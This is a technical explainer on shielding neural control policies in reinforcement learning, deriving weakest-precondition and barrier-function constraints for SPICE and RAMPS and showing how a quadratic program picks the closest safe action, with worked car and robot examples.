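# Runtime shielding of a neural policy with weakest-precondition constraints over a finite horizon

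## What is a shield, and what is a weakest precondition?

Shielding is a way to keep a system out of dangerous states while a neural network controls it. The shield is a separate piece of software between the network and the system. It checks each action the network proposes and, if the action could lead to harm, substitutes a different one. One family of shields bases this check on weakest preconditions, a tool developed in the 1970s to prove computer programs correct.

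### States, actions and the loop

Most work on shields belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. At each time step, the system is in some state, such as a car's position and velocity, and receives an action, such as an acceleration. It then moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The policy, here a neural network, is the function that proposes an action for each state.

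Safety is defined by a set of unsafe states, which for the car could be all the states in which it exceeds the speed limit. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022), which introduced the shield SPICE, assigns a cost of 1 to every unsafe state and 0 to every other, so a car slightly over the limit has the same cost as one far over it.

Without a shield, designers usually discourage unsafe actions by lowering their reward, or by adding a separate penalty that training has to keep below a threshold. But as Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalties during learning don't guarantee that the finished policy will never choose an unsafe action. The problem is worse during training, because the policy has to try actions to find out what they do. With a shield, the policy reads the state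 and can propose any action, the shield allows or replaces it, the system moves to a new state, and the loop repeats. This loop can run both during training and after deployment.

Checking only the next state is often not enough. Suppose a car is 11 metres from a wall and moving at 5 metres per second, and its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 1 metre per second in each one-second step. Under full braking it covers 5 metres, then 4, then 3, so it hits the wall in the third second. The crash is already unavoidable, but a check of only the next two states would not detect it.

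For this reason a shield looks several steps ahead, and the number of steps is its horizon, H. Anderson and colleagues call an action safe if the system can follow it with some sequence of H − 1 further actions and stay out of the unsafe states for all H steps. Other shields require safety forever, and their designers compute them in advance by solving a game against the environment. That requirement can be too strict for systems with chance events, because an event with a tiny probability at every step will almost surely happen at some point. Könighofer and colleagues therefore also describe shields with a finite horizon, which might be the length of a mission, the expected life of a battery or the time a safety procedure takes.

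### Correcting before or after the choice

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the policy's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes both, calling them preemptive and post-posed shielding respectively.

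A pre-shield leaves the final choice to the learning algorithm, which may have learned which of the safe actions earns the most reward. It is simple to add to the several popular algorithms that already have versions accepting a list of forbidden actions, but can be awkward to add to others. A post-shield works with almost any algorithm because it needs only the policy's proposed action. However, careless integration can slow learning, for example by crediting the proposed action with a reward that the replacement earned.

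SPICE is a post-shield. Because an acceleration can take any value in a range, no finite list can cover all the safe actions, so SPICE describes them with inequalities. When the proposed action violates these inequalities, SPICE substitutes the closest action that satisfies them.

A shield could prevent every collision by keeping a car parked forever, but the car would be useless. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require minimum interference as well as safety, meaning that the shield may forbid an action only if that action could endanger safe behaviour. The shield's check should be just strict enough to exclude every dangerous action. Programming theory has had a precise notion of such a condition, the weakest precondition, for half a century.

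### Dijkstra's weakest precondition

In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, Dijkstra (1975) defined the weakest precondition of a program S for a requirement R, written wp(S, R), as the condition on the starting state that is necessary and sufficient for S to finish properly and leave R true. He credited the underlying approach to Tony Hoare, whose 1969 preconditions were sufficient to rule out a wrong result. Dijkstra wanted preconditions that were also necessary, and that guaranteed that the program would finish.

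A weakest precondition is the condition on a program's starting state that guarantees a required result while ruling out as few starting states as possible. For example, the program x := x + 1 raises x by one, and we might require x > 0 afterwards. Dijkstra's rule for assignments replaces the variable in the requirement with the expression assigned to it, so x > 0 becomes x + 1 > 0, which is the same as x > −1. This condition admits exactly the starting values that work. The condition x > 5 would also guarantee the result, but it needlessly excludes values such as 0. The condition x > −2 would not guarantee it, since a start at −1.5 ends at −0.5.

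Dijkstra gave a second rule for programs of several lines, wp("S1; S2", R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R)). The rule works backwards, so the condition that must hold before the last line becomes the requirement for the line before it. Suppose the program first sets x := x + 1 and then x := 2x − 6, again with the requirement x > 0. Before the last line, 2x − 6 > 0 must hold, which means x > 3. Before the first line, x + 1 > 3 must hold, so the starting value must satisfy x > 2. This calculation covers every starting value using only substitution, while running the program would test one value at a time.

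Both examples have a single possible outcome. Dijkstra's main interest in the paper was in programs that may do one of several things from the same starting state. His simplest example sets m to the larger of x and y using two branches, one that can run when x ≥ y and another that can run when y ≥ x. If the numbers are equal, either branch may run. Dijkstra admitted to "considerable mental resistance" before taking such programs seriously, because on the machines of the time, behaviour that nobody could reproduce usually meant a hardware fault. For these programs, the weakest precondition must ensure that every branch that could run leads to an acceptable state.

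The same caution handles measurement error, gusts of wind and flawed predictions. Suppose the step is x := x + 1 + e, where e is unknown but lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The requirement x > 0 becomes x + 1 + e > 0, which has to hold for every possible e. The worst case is e = −0.5, so the condition is x > −0.5, whereas without the error it would be x > −1. This excludes a start at −0.7, which would turn out well if the error were zero but could also end at −0.2. Shrinking a condition by the worst effect of the error is called tightening, and a shield needs it when the next state can't be predicted exactly.

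Two further properties from Dijkstra's paper matter for shields. If all parts of a requirement must hold, we can compute the weakest precondition of each part separately and require all of them. If at least one part must hold, accepting any start that meets one of the separate preconditions never admits a bad start, but it can reject good ones unless the program is deterministic. For example, suppose a step adds an error of at most 0.5 in either direction to x, and x must end up either at most 0 or at least 0. Every number meets this requirement, so every start is acceptable, but the separate preconditions allow only x ≤ −0.5 or x ≥ 0.5.

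### A model in the place of the program

These rules don't require S to be software. In SPICE, the "program" is a model of the environment, a formula that takes a state x and an action u and returns the next state. The requirement on the output is that the next state be safe. Because the model may be wrong by some amount, Anderson and colleagues let it return a set of possible next states, f(x, u). A condition on the present is the weakest precondition of a condition on the next state if it guarantees that the next-state condition holds for every member of f(x, u), and if every other condition with this guarantee implies it.

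Dijkstra's weakest precondition identifies the good starting states for a fixed program. A shield gets its starting state from sensors, so it uses the precondition to identify safe actions instead. Suppose the model is x := x + a + e, where a is the action and e is again an error of at most 0.5, and x must stay above 0. Substituting the model into x > 0 and assuming the worst-case error gives x + a − 0.5 > 0. If x is now 2, this simplifies to a > −1.5, which the shield can check for any proposed action. Over a longer horizon, the same procedure eliminates the future states one by one but keeps the future actions as variables, because they haven't been chosen yet.

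This calculation leaves out the policy. The definition of a safe action requires only that suitable follow-up actions exist, whether or not the policy would propose them. The shield will check the policy's next proposal at the next step. If the calculation included the policy, the future actions would be the network's outputs in future states, and each substitution would write the whole network into the formula.

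Keeping the network out of the proof avoids the difficulty of verifying it. In the dissertation *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning*, Anderson (2023), SPICE's first author, explains that neural networks have too many dimensions for existing verification tools. Testing can't replace verification, because a network can behave well on nearly all inputs and fail on a few unusual ones. In a well-known case from image recognition, a tiny change to a picture of a panda led a network to classify it as a gibbon. Verification is harder still when a network controls a machine, because its actions have consequences over time and a proof about a single output is not enough. Training also produces a long series of networks, each of which acts in the real environment to gather data, so someone would have to verify every one. A shield that ignores the network's inner workings needs no new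 proof when the network changes.

A shield needs a good model, though, because its guarantees are always relative to that model, as Könighofer and colleagues stress. It can prevent the system from reaching any state that the model marks as a collision, but it cannot ensure that a camera system has recognised the obstacle. Shielding still requires us to answer a question about the physical system, but this is often easier than answering one about the neural network.

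### From the first shields to RAMPS

Roderick Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for reactive systems, which continually respond to inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a 2018 AAAI conference paper. Their shields rely on a simplified, finite model of the environment and on rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related method that uses a theorem prover for the checking and continuous quantities instead of a finite set of states.

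Revel, which Greg Anderson and others published in 2020, also targets continuous systems. It pairs the network with a simpler controller and a set of states that this controller provably never leaves. Revel executes the network's action only if every state that could follow lies inside the set. Otherwise, the simpler controller acts. Anderson uses "shield" only for this fallback controller and calls the checking part a monitor, whereas in SPICE a single procedure both checks and corrects. Revel's guarantee always holds if its description of the environment covers everything that can happen, but someone has to supply that description in advance.

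SPICE, presented at ICLR in 2023, removed this need. It learns the model from data and computes a new weakest precondition at every step. The tradeoff is that its safety guarantee is only probabilistic and does not cover the first round of training, when there is no model yet.

*Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026), also published at ICLR three years later, introduced RAMPS. Anderson is a co-author, and the paper compares RAMPS with SPICE and other methods. SPICE makes a new linear approximation around each state, while RAMPS uses one linear model for the whole system. RAMPS has run on a simulated humanoid whose state consists of 348 numbers. The paper describes its constraints as a multi-step control barrier function, not as weakest preconditions. In control theory, a control barrier function measures distance from danger and may shrink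 only at a limited rate. The constraints are still derived much as in SPICE, by writing each future state in terms of the present state and the actions, then subtracting the worst-case effect of model error. The rate limit makes the condition somewhat stricter than the weakest precondition, because an action may be rejected merely for approaching the boundary too fast.

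## How does a safety requirement become constraints on actions?

A requirement such as "stay below the speed limit for the next five steps" is about future states, but a shield can change only actions. SPICE turns the requirement into constraints on actions by substituting its model into the requirement, once for every step of the horizon. If the requirement and the model are both linear, the constraints are linear inequalities in the actions.

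### A linear requirement and a linear model

The requirement is built from inequalities of the form p·x + q ≤ 0, where x is the state, p contains one weight for each number in the state, and p·x is the weighted sum of those numbers. If a car's state consists of its position and velocity, the weights (0, 1) and q = −1 give v − 1 ≤ 0, which is a speed limit of 1. Each inequality allows the states on one side of a flat boundary. Several inequalities together describe a polyhedron, with one inequality for each face.

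The model gives the next state as Ax + Bu + c + Δ, where x is the current state and u is the action. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, B describes the effect of the action, and c is a constant drift. The last term, Δ, is the model's unknown error. The shield assumes that each component of Δ lies between −ε and ε.

Few real systems are this simple, and the model that SPICE learns is more complicated too. The weakest precondition of a complex model, such as a deep neural network, is intractable to compute, so Anderson and colleagues use a linear approximation of the learned model that is accurate near the current state and the proposed action. Substituting a linear model into a linear inequality gives another linear inequality, however many times we repeat the step.

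### Working backwards from the last state

Anderson's dissertation gives the procedure line by line, starting with a formula that requires every state from step 1 to step H to be safe. The current state is not in the formula because no action can change it. The future states are unknown, so they appear as variables.

The procedure replaces the last state with the model's expression for it, which contains the previous state and the action between the two. It repeats this for each earlier state, back to the state at step 1. With a horizon of three, the variables are initially x₁, x₂ and x₃. After one replacement they are x₁, x₂ and u₂, after two they are x₁, u₁ and u₂, and after three they are x₀, u₀, u₁ and u₂. The current state x₀ is known, so the shield inserts its value and only the three actions remain.

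Every replacement also introduces an unknown error Δ. If the inequality gives the state the weights p, the error adds p·Δ to the left-hand side. SPICE tightens the inequality by the largest possible value of p·Δ, which occurs when the error is +ε in each component with a positive weight and −ε in each component with a negative weight. For example, if the weights are (2, −3) and ε is 0.1, the worst error is (0.1, −0.1), which adds 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. In general, the worst error adds ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, written ε‖p‖₁.

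Two inequalities can have different worst errors. If a car has a maximum and a minimum speed, an upward error in velocity threatens the maximum and a downward error threatens the minimum. The shield must allow for both errors because either could occur, even though they can't occur at the same time. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) explains why treating each inequality separately is no more conservative than treating them together. In its example, the requirements are x₁ + d₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ + d₂ ≤ 0, where the unknowns d₁ and d₂ are at least 0 and add up to at most 1. Either unknown could equal 1, though not both at once, so x₁ and x₂ must both be at most −1.

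The worst case within a single inequality depends on which errors we consider possible. SPICE and RAMPS allow every component of the error to reach ε at once, so with weights (1, 1) the worst case is 2ε. If we knew that the error vector's Euclidean length was at most ε, the formulas that Gorissen and colleagues list would give only about 1.41ε. The componentwise assumption is safe in both cases, but it rules out some actions that the bound on length would allow.

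### The car example in full

Anderson and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a car on a straight road. In each step, the position increases by 0.1v, and the velocity v becomes v + 0.1a + e, where a is the acceleration and e is an error of at most 0.01 in either direction. The speed limit is 1, the car's current velocity is 0.9, and the horizon is two steps. The requirement is therefore

v₁ ≤ 1 and v₂ ≤ 1.

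We replace the last velocity first. According to the model, v₂ is v₁ + 0.1a₁ + e, and the worst error is 0.01. This gives

v₁ ≤ 1 and v₁ + 0.1a₁ + 0.01 ≤ 1.

Now v₁ appears in both inequalities. In each of them we replace it with v₀ + 0.1a₀ + 0.01, again with the worst error, and get

v₀ + 0.1a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1 and v₀ + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1.

With v₀ = 0.9, these become 0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1, which simplify to

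a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8.

If the model were perfect, both limits would be 1. Tightening lowers the limit on a₀ by 0.1 and the limit on the sum by 0.2, because two errors may have added up by the second step.

On a graph with a₀ on the horizontal axis and a₁ on the vertical axis, the allowed pairs of accelerations lie to the left of a vertical line at a₀ = 0.9 and below a diagonal line through (0, 0.8) and (0.8, 0). The lines cross at (0.9, −0.1), where the worst errors would bring the car to a speed of exactly 1 in both steps. Because of the diagonal, the limit on a₁ depends on a₀. If the car accelerates by 0.3 now, it can accelerate by up to 0.5 in the next step, but if it accelerates by 0.85 now, it must then brake by at least 0.05 to stay safe.

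Anderson and colleagues describe the region as a triangle, but the two inequalities alone leave it unbounded to the left and below. It becomes a triangle only if the accelerations also have lower limits. For example, if the car can't brake, so neither acceleration can be negative, the corners are (0, 0), (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8). The limit a₀ ≤ 0.9 then has no effect, since a₀ can't exceed 0.8. A shield's constraints therefore need to include the physical limits of the actions, or the shield may rely on braking that the car can't do.

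### The general formula

The same steps give a formula for any face of the polyhedron and any step j within the horizon. We start from p·xⱼ + q ≤ 0 and replace xⱼ. The worst error adds ε‖p‖₁, and the inequality now contains p·Axⱼ₋₁, so the weights on the earlier state are pᵀA (p written as a row and multiplied by A). When we replace xⱼ₋₁, the worst error adds ε‖pᵀA‖₁, and the weights on the state before it are pᵀA². After j replacements, the inequality is

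p·[Aʲx₀ + Σ Aʲ⁻¹⁻ᵏ(Buₖ + c)] + q + ε Σ ‖pᵀAᵏ‖₁ ≤ 0,

where both sums run over k from 0 to j − 1. Ambadkar and colleagues use the same expressions in RAMPS, but derive them by predicting forwards from the current state.

The square brackets contain the state that the model predicts for step j if every error is zero. The first term, Aʲx₀, is where the system would go without any actions or drift. The action uₖ changes the state by Buₖ one step later, and this change evolves for another j − 1 − k steps, so the formula multiplies it by A that many times. The drift c enters at every step and evolves in the same way. The final sum, the tightening, adds up the worst effects of all j errors.

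For the speed limit, the weights are (0, 1), and multiplying them by the car's A leaves them unchanged. Each error therefore counts fully at every later step, and the tightening is 0.01 after one step and 0.02 after two, as in the example. For a position limit, the weights start as (1, 0), then become (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.2), because an error in velocity moves the car a little further off course at every later step. If position and velocity could both have errors of up to ε, the tightening at step 3 would be ε(1 + 1.1 + 1.2) = 3.3ε.

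In other systems, the matrix A can make errors grow much faster. Suppose the state is a single number and A multiplies it by 1.5 at every step. The tightening for a simple upper limit is then 4.75ε after three steps and about 113ε after ten. If A halves the state instead, old errors fade and the tightening never reaches 2ε. A one-step error bound that is small enough for a stable system can therefore be too large to be useful over ten steps in an unstable one.

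Once the shield inserts the current state, the only unknowns in the formula are the actions, so it becomes one linear inequality in u₀ to uⱼ₋₁. It requires a single sequence of actions that works whatever the errors turn out to be, as if the shield had to choose all the actions in advance.

Each face gives one inequality per step, so the total is H times the number of faces. The car has one face and two steps, hence two inequalities. Ambadkar and colleagues constrained 21 velocities of their simulated humanoid at once. If each velocity has an upper and a lower limit, there are 42 faces, and a horizon of five steps gives 210 inequalities. The humanoid's action consists of 17 numbers, so the inequalities contain 85 unknowns over the five steps. The number of inequalities grows linearly with the horizon and depends on the size of the state only through the number of faces.

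The weights also take little computation, since each extra step needs only one more multiplication by A. RAMPS uses the same A and B until it retrains its model, so it can reuse the weights between time steps and update only the terms that contain the current state. SPICE has to recalculate the weights for each new approximation.

### Safe regions with several pieces

Often no single polyhedron can describe the safe region, for example when a robot has to drive around an obstacle. SPICE therefore also accepts a union of polyhedra, where a state is safe if it lies in at least one of them. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a robot on a plane that is safe if x ≥ 2 or y ≤ 1. With a horizon of two, the requirement is

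(x₁ ≥ 2 or y₁ ≤ 1) and (x₂ ≥ 2 or y₂ ≤ 1).

The robot could be in either piece at either step, which makes four cases. In general, N pieces and H steps give N to the power H cases, so four pieces and five steps already give 1,024. To avoid this growth, SPICE swaps the "and" with the "or" and requires the robot to stay in the same piece throughout:

(x₁ ≥ 2 and x₂ ≥ 2) or (y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≤ 1).

This leaves only one case for each piece, and the backward procedure can treat each case separately. In this example, the position changes by 0.1 times the velocity in each step, the velocity changes by 0.1 times the acceleration, and there is no error. For the piece x ≥ 2, substitution gives

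x₀ + 0.1v₀ ≥ 2 and x₀ + 0.2v₀ + 0.01a₀ ≥ 2,

where v₀ and a₀ are the velocity and acceleration in the x direction. The inequalities for y ≤ 1 have the same form. No acceleration appears in the inequality for the first step, because an acceleration changes the velocity first and the position one step later (the position has relative degree two). That inequality is already true or false before the shield considers any action.

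The swap can't make an unsafe plan acceptable, because a robot that stays in one safe piece is safe. However, it rejects safe plans that move from one piece to another within the horizon. Anderson and colleagues argue that this matters less when the pieces overlap. Here they overlap where x ≥ 2 and y ≤ 1. The robot can enter the overlap under a plan that stays within x ≥ 2, and from there the shield can accept a plan that stays within y ≤ 1. If two pieces only touch along a shared face, the designer can add a third piece that extends across it. But the robot must be able to stop or turn within the overlap, because every accepted plan must stay in one piece for the full horizon.

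The swap even helps at corners. Suppose the robot moves in one step from (2, 1.05), which satisfies x ≥ 2, to (1.95, 1), which satisfies y ≤ 1. Both states are safe, but halfway between them the robot is at (1.975, 1.025), which is unsafe. A shield that checked only whether each state was in some safe piece would accept this move. SPICE would reject it, because no single piece contains both states. Each piece is convex, so a straight line between two points in it never leaves it.

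Treating the pieces separately can reject additional plans when the model has an error. Anderson and colleagues write the weakest precondition of "piece one or piece two" as equal to the weakest precondition of piece one or that of piece two. Dijkstra's rule for "or" implies that this equality is guaranteed only when the model has no error. With an error, SPICE may reject an action even if all its outcomes are safe, so the shield is stricter than a true weakest precondition but not less safe.

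### RAMPS and the decay parameter λ

RAMPS uses the same predicted states and the same tightening, but requires more than safety. For each face it compares the future state with the current one:

p·[Aʲx₀ + Σ Aʲ⁻¹⁻ᵏ(Buₖ + c)] + q + ε Σ ‖pᵀAᵏ‖₁ ≤ λʲ(p·x₀ + q).

The left-hand side is the one we derived above. The right-hand side is now λʲ(p·x + q) instead of zero, where x is the current state and the designer chooses λ. A safe state has a margin of −(p·x + q), which for the car is the speed limit minus its velocity. The condition requires the margin at step j to be at least λʲ times the current margin, even with the worst errors. With λ = 0.5, the car must keep at least half of its current margin after one step and a quarter after two.

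If λ is 0, the right-hand side is 0 for every step j, and the condition becomes the weakest-precondition inequality. Ambadkar and colleagues don't use this limiting case, because their robust condition requires λ to be greater than 0. Other papers on barrier functions write 1 − γ instead of λ. In *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020) note that at γ = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0, their barrier condition requires only that the next state be safe.

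When the current state is inside the safe region, p·x₀ + q is negative, so a positive λ makes the right-hand side negative, which makes the condition stricter. For the car at a velocity of 0.9, the two inequalities become a₀ ≤ 0.9 − λ and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8 − λ².

| λ | Limit on a₀ | Limit on a₀ + a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weakest precondition) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

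With the plan a₀ = 0.5 and a₁ = 0, the car would reach 0.96 and then 0.97 under the worst errors, so it would stay below the speed limit for the whole horizon. The plan satisfies the weakest precondition, but RAMPS with λ = 0.5 rejects it because the margin would shrink from 0.1 to 0.04 in one step.

At λ = 1 the margin cannot shrink at all, so the car has to brake slightly at any speed in case an error speeds it up. Even at a speed of 0.2, far below the limit, the shield wouldn't let the car accelerate, whereas the weakest precondition would allow an acceleration of up to 7.9 in the first step. With a high λ, the shield therefore interferes far more than the minimum that Alshiekh and colleagues asked for.

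Outside the safe region, p·x₀ + q is positive, so a positive λ instead makes the condition looser than the weakest precondition. If the car were travelling at 1.2, λ = 0.5 would allow a velocity of up to 1.1 after one step and 1.05 after two, even with the worst errors. The weakest precondition would require the car to return to 1 immediately, and it might not be able to brake that hard.

RAMPS also leaves out some inequalities. For each face, Ambadkar and colleagues start at the first step in which an action can affect it, so the robot's position would have no constraint at step 1. *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding (Student Abstract)* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account, imposes the condition at every step from 1 to H. Leaving out a step makes sense when λ is positive, because a robot that is safely moving towards a wall may lose too much of its margin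 in the next step whatever it does. No action could then satisfy the inequality, and including it would leave the shield with no solution.

A plain safety constraint has no effect until danger is within the horizon, which is one reason to demand more than safety. Zeng and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which a moving point had to get around a circular obstacle. Their controllers planned the whole movement, whereas a shield only corrects a policy's actions, but they used the same two kinds of constraint. With plain distance constraints, the controller found no solution when it planned five steps ahead. With 7, 15 or 30 steps it succeeded, but the point always came right up to the obstacle's edge. With barrier constraints, the controller succeeded with five steps at every setting tested. The smallest distance to the obstacle was 0.11 at λ = 0.5 and 1.48 at λ = 0.9. Each calculation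 took about 0.028 seconds, compared with 0.062 seconds for the distance constraints with 30 steps.

The result doesn't apply exactly to RAMPS, partly because Zeng and colleagues compare each predicted state with the one before it, while RAMPS compares every predicted state with the current one. Suppose λ is 0.5, there is no model error, and the margin goes from 0.1 to 0.09 and then to 0.03. RAMPS accepts this, since 0.03 is more than a quarter of 0.1. The step-by-step version rejects it, since 0.03 is less than half of 0.09. RAMPS therefore gives the policy more freedom after the first step, and at λ = 0.5 its condition at step 5 requires only about 3 per cent of the current margin to remain.

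A stricter condition can also leave no acceptable action. Under the definition in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a function is a barrier function only if every safe state has an action that satisfies the condition. The distance to a face of the safe region may not meet this requirement. The car that could no longer brake in time for the wall was still in a safe state, so the distance to the wall is not a barrier function. Zeng and colleagues describe choosing γ as a tradeoff between safety and feasibility, and leave open how to choose it automatically. Ambadkar and colleagues found that when λ was too strict, RAMPS had more violations and lower rewards, because too often no action satisfied the shield's constraints.

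## How does the shield choose which action to pass on?

The inequalities usually allow many actions, so SPICE and RAMPS pick the allowed action closest to the policy's proposal. If the proposal is itself allowed, the shield passes it on unchanged.

### The quadratic program

Write u* for the proposed action. The shield searches for a whole sequence of H actions, starting with u₀, that satisfies all the inequalities and makes

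‖u₀ − u*‖²

as small as possible. This expression is the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. Squaring doesn't change which action is closest, but it turns the search into a quadratic program (QP), the minimisation of a quadratic function under linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly.

The solver minimizes the distance between the first action, u₀, and the policy's proposed action, u*. Later actions appear only in the constraints, so the solver may choose any follow-up that keeps the system safe. If u* has at least one acceptable follow-up, the smallest distance is zero and the solver returns u₀ = u*, so the shield needs no separate test of whether the proposal is safe.

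A single polyhedron has exactly one closest first action, if any action qualifies. Many follow-ups may be suitable, but it doesn't matter which one the solver finds. As Ambadkar and colleagues explain, the shield computes the later actions only to make sure that a feasible trajectory exists, then discards them. It executes u₀, reads the new state and solves a new QP. Control engineers call this receding-horizon control because the end of the plan moves one step forward each time.

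The closest allowed action depends on the units used to measure actions. Suppose an action consists of two numbers that may add up to at most 1, and the policy proposes (1, 1). The closest allowed action is (0.5, 0.5). If the designer weights the squared change in the first number four times as heavily as that in the second, the closest allowed action becomes (0.8, 0.2). SPICE and RAMPS use the unweighted distance, so measuring steering in degrees instead of radians will change their corrections unless the actions are rescaled.

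### The car's acceleration

In the car example, the constraints on the next two accelerations were a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. Suppose the policy proposes an acceleration of 1, which violates the first constraint.

If the car can brake afterwards, the shield returns 0.9, because any a₁ of −0.1 or less satisfies the second constraint. If the car can't brake, a₁ is at least 0, so a₀ can be at most 0.8, which is what the shield returns. If the brakes could reach only −0.05, the shield would return 0.85.

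Anderson and colleagues give 0.8 as the answer, which fits the triangle in their figure. But the QP they print has no limits on the actions, and with the two inequalities alone it would return 0.9. A car that can't brake could then accelerate by 0.9 and reach a speed of exactly 1, and one more upward error would push it to 1.01. The QP in RAMPS includes limits on every action in the sequence.

So whether an action is allowed depends on which actions can follow it. All three cases have the same state, proposal and speed limit, and differ only in the brakes. If a car's brakes wear out, its shield must restrict acceleration more, even though accelerating has the same effect as before.

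Solving the problem again at every step also recovers some of the caution in the original plan. Suppose the car can brake and executes 0.9. The model predicts a speed of 0.99, and the plan was to brake by at least 0.1 next. But that much braking is necessary only if the error turns out to be the worst possible:

| Error in the first step | New speed | New limit on the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
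| −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| +0.01 | 1.00 | −0.1 |

After an acceleration of 0.8 and an error of +0.01, the car without brakes is travelling at 0.99, and the new constraints require its next two accelerations to add up to at most −0.1. No action satisfies them, so a backup controller has to take over.

### Small corrections now, large ones later

The QP counts only the first correction, so it lets the policy continue until the last moment. Suppose the car can brake and the policy proposes an acceleration of 1 in both steps. The shield allows 0.9, a correction of 0.1. If there is no error, it must then cut the next proposal from 1 to 0, a correction ten times as large. If the shield minimised the sum of both squared corrections, it would plan accelerations of 0.4 and 0.4.

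*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) studies this problem in safety filters from control engineering, which are closely related to these shields. The standard filter also minimises only the first correction. When a controller keeps steering towards a limit, the filter pushes the system back, the controller approaches again, and the system starts to oscillate, which engineers call chattering. Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee, because an error bound measured during smooth motion may not hold when the commands change rapidly.

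Their alternative minimises the sum of the corrections over the next M steps. This requires a forecast of what the controller will propose, so they run the controller on the model for M steps and record its proposals. The forecast affects only this sum, not the safety constraints, so a bad forecast can lead to clumsy corrections but can't make an unsafe plan acceptable.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the idea on a small quadrotor drone. Its controller was meant to fly it back and forth along a path reaching 1.5 metres to either side, but the filter had to keep it within 0.75 metres. They also tried a third filter, which minimises the first correction plus a penalty on rapid changes in the command. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 time steps each.

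| | First correction only | Ten corrections | First correction and penalty on rapid changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of change of commands (m/s) | 30.26 | 6.18 | 15.86 |
| Largest correction (m) | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Number of corrections | 76 | 194 | 299 |

With ten corrections in the sum, the oscillation near the limits shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres, but the filter intervened more than twice as often because it started earlier. In the car example, if the policy proposes 0.5 in both steps, the standard shield lets the first 0.5 pass, since the car can still limit its next acceleration to 0.3. A shield that counts both corrections changes that first action to 0.4. This alters a safe action, which goes against the minimum interference that Alshiekh and colleagues asked for.

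I still think the trade-off is worthwhile for a drone, but less clearly so for a policy that is exploring during training. There is no conflict far from the limits. In a simulation of a fast but safe movement, neither the standard filter nor the multi-step filter changed anything, while the filter that penalises rapid changes pulled the system well off its path. SPICE and RAMPS both minimise only the first correction, so they can chatter too.

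The closest safe action is also not always the safe action that the policy is most likely to choose. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and its policy steers to −1 or +1 with equal probability. The safe values run from −1 to 0.2. If the policy draws +1, the shield returns 0.2, which the policy would hardly ever pick, although −1 is safe and is one of its two preferred actions. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) addresses such cases by comparing the filter's output with the policy's whole distribution of actions instead of one draw from it. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. This requires solving a nonlinear optimisation problem at each step, whereas SPICE and RAMPS solve only a QP.

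An action's closeness to the one the policy proposed doesn't measure its reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (2020) points out that a policy trained without accounting for the projection may no longer be optimal once its actions are projected onto the safe set.

### One program for each piece

A QP requires the allowed action sequences to form a single polyhedron, which they generally don't if the safe region is a union of several pieces. If the system may change pieces at every step, each possible sequence of pieces needs a separate QP. With four pieces and five steps, there are 4^5 = 1,024 QPs.

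An optimiser can avoid trying every case by treating the choices as extra yes-or-no variables, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. Solving it can still take exponential time in the worst case. *Real-Time Quadrotor Trajectory Optimization with Time-Triggered Corridor Constraints* (2022), on drones flying through connected corridors, describes computation time that increases exponentially with trajectory length and the number of corridors.

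SPICE's shield requires the system to stay in one polyhedron of the safe region for the whole horizon, so it solves one quadratic program (QP) per polyhedron and passes on the action with the smallest correction. RAMPS, as published, doesn't need this step because Ambadkar and colleagues write the shield's constraints for a single polyhedron, although their definition of safety allows unions.

Take the robot that is safe if x ≥ 2 or y ≤ 1, again with a horizon of two and no model error. Suppose it is at (2.1, 0.9) with velocity (−0.6, 0.7), so it is moving up and to the left, towards the unsafe corner. The policy proposes no acceleration. To stay within x ≥ 2, the robot needs

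2.1 − 0.12 + 0.01aₓ ≥ 2,

which means a horizontal acceleration of at least 2. To stay within y ≤ 1, it needs

0.9 + 0.14 + 0.01a_y ≤ 1,

which means a vertical acceleration of −4 or less. The positions after one step are safe in both cases. The two QPs return (2, 0) and (0, −4), and the shield executes (2, 0) because it is closer to the proposal. The robot slows its leftward motion and continues upwards.

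With several pieces, a small change in the proposal can produce a large change in the executed action. If the policy had proposed (0, −1.9), the shield would have returned (2, −1.9). For (0, −2.1), it would have returned (0, −4), because the second piece is closer to that proposal. This can't happen with a single polyhedron and fixed constraints, because projection never moves two proposals further apart.

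### A safe path that the swap forbids

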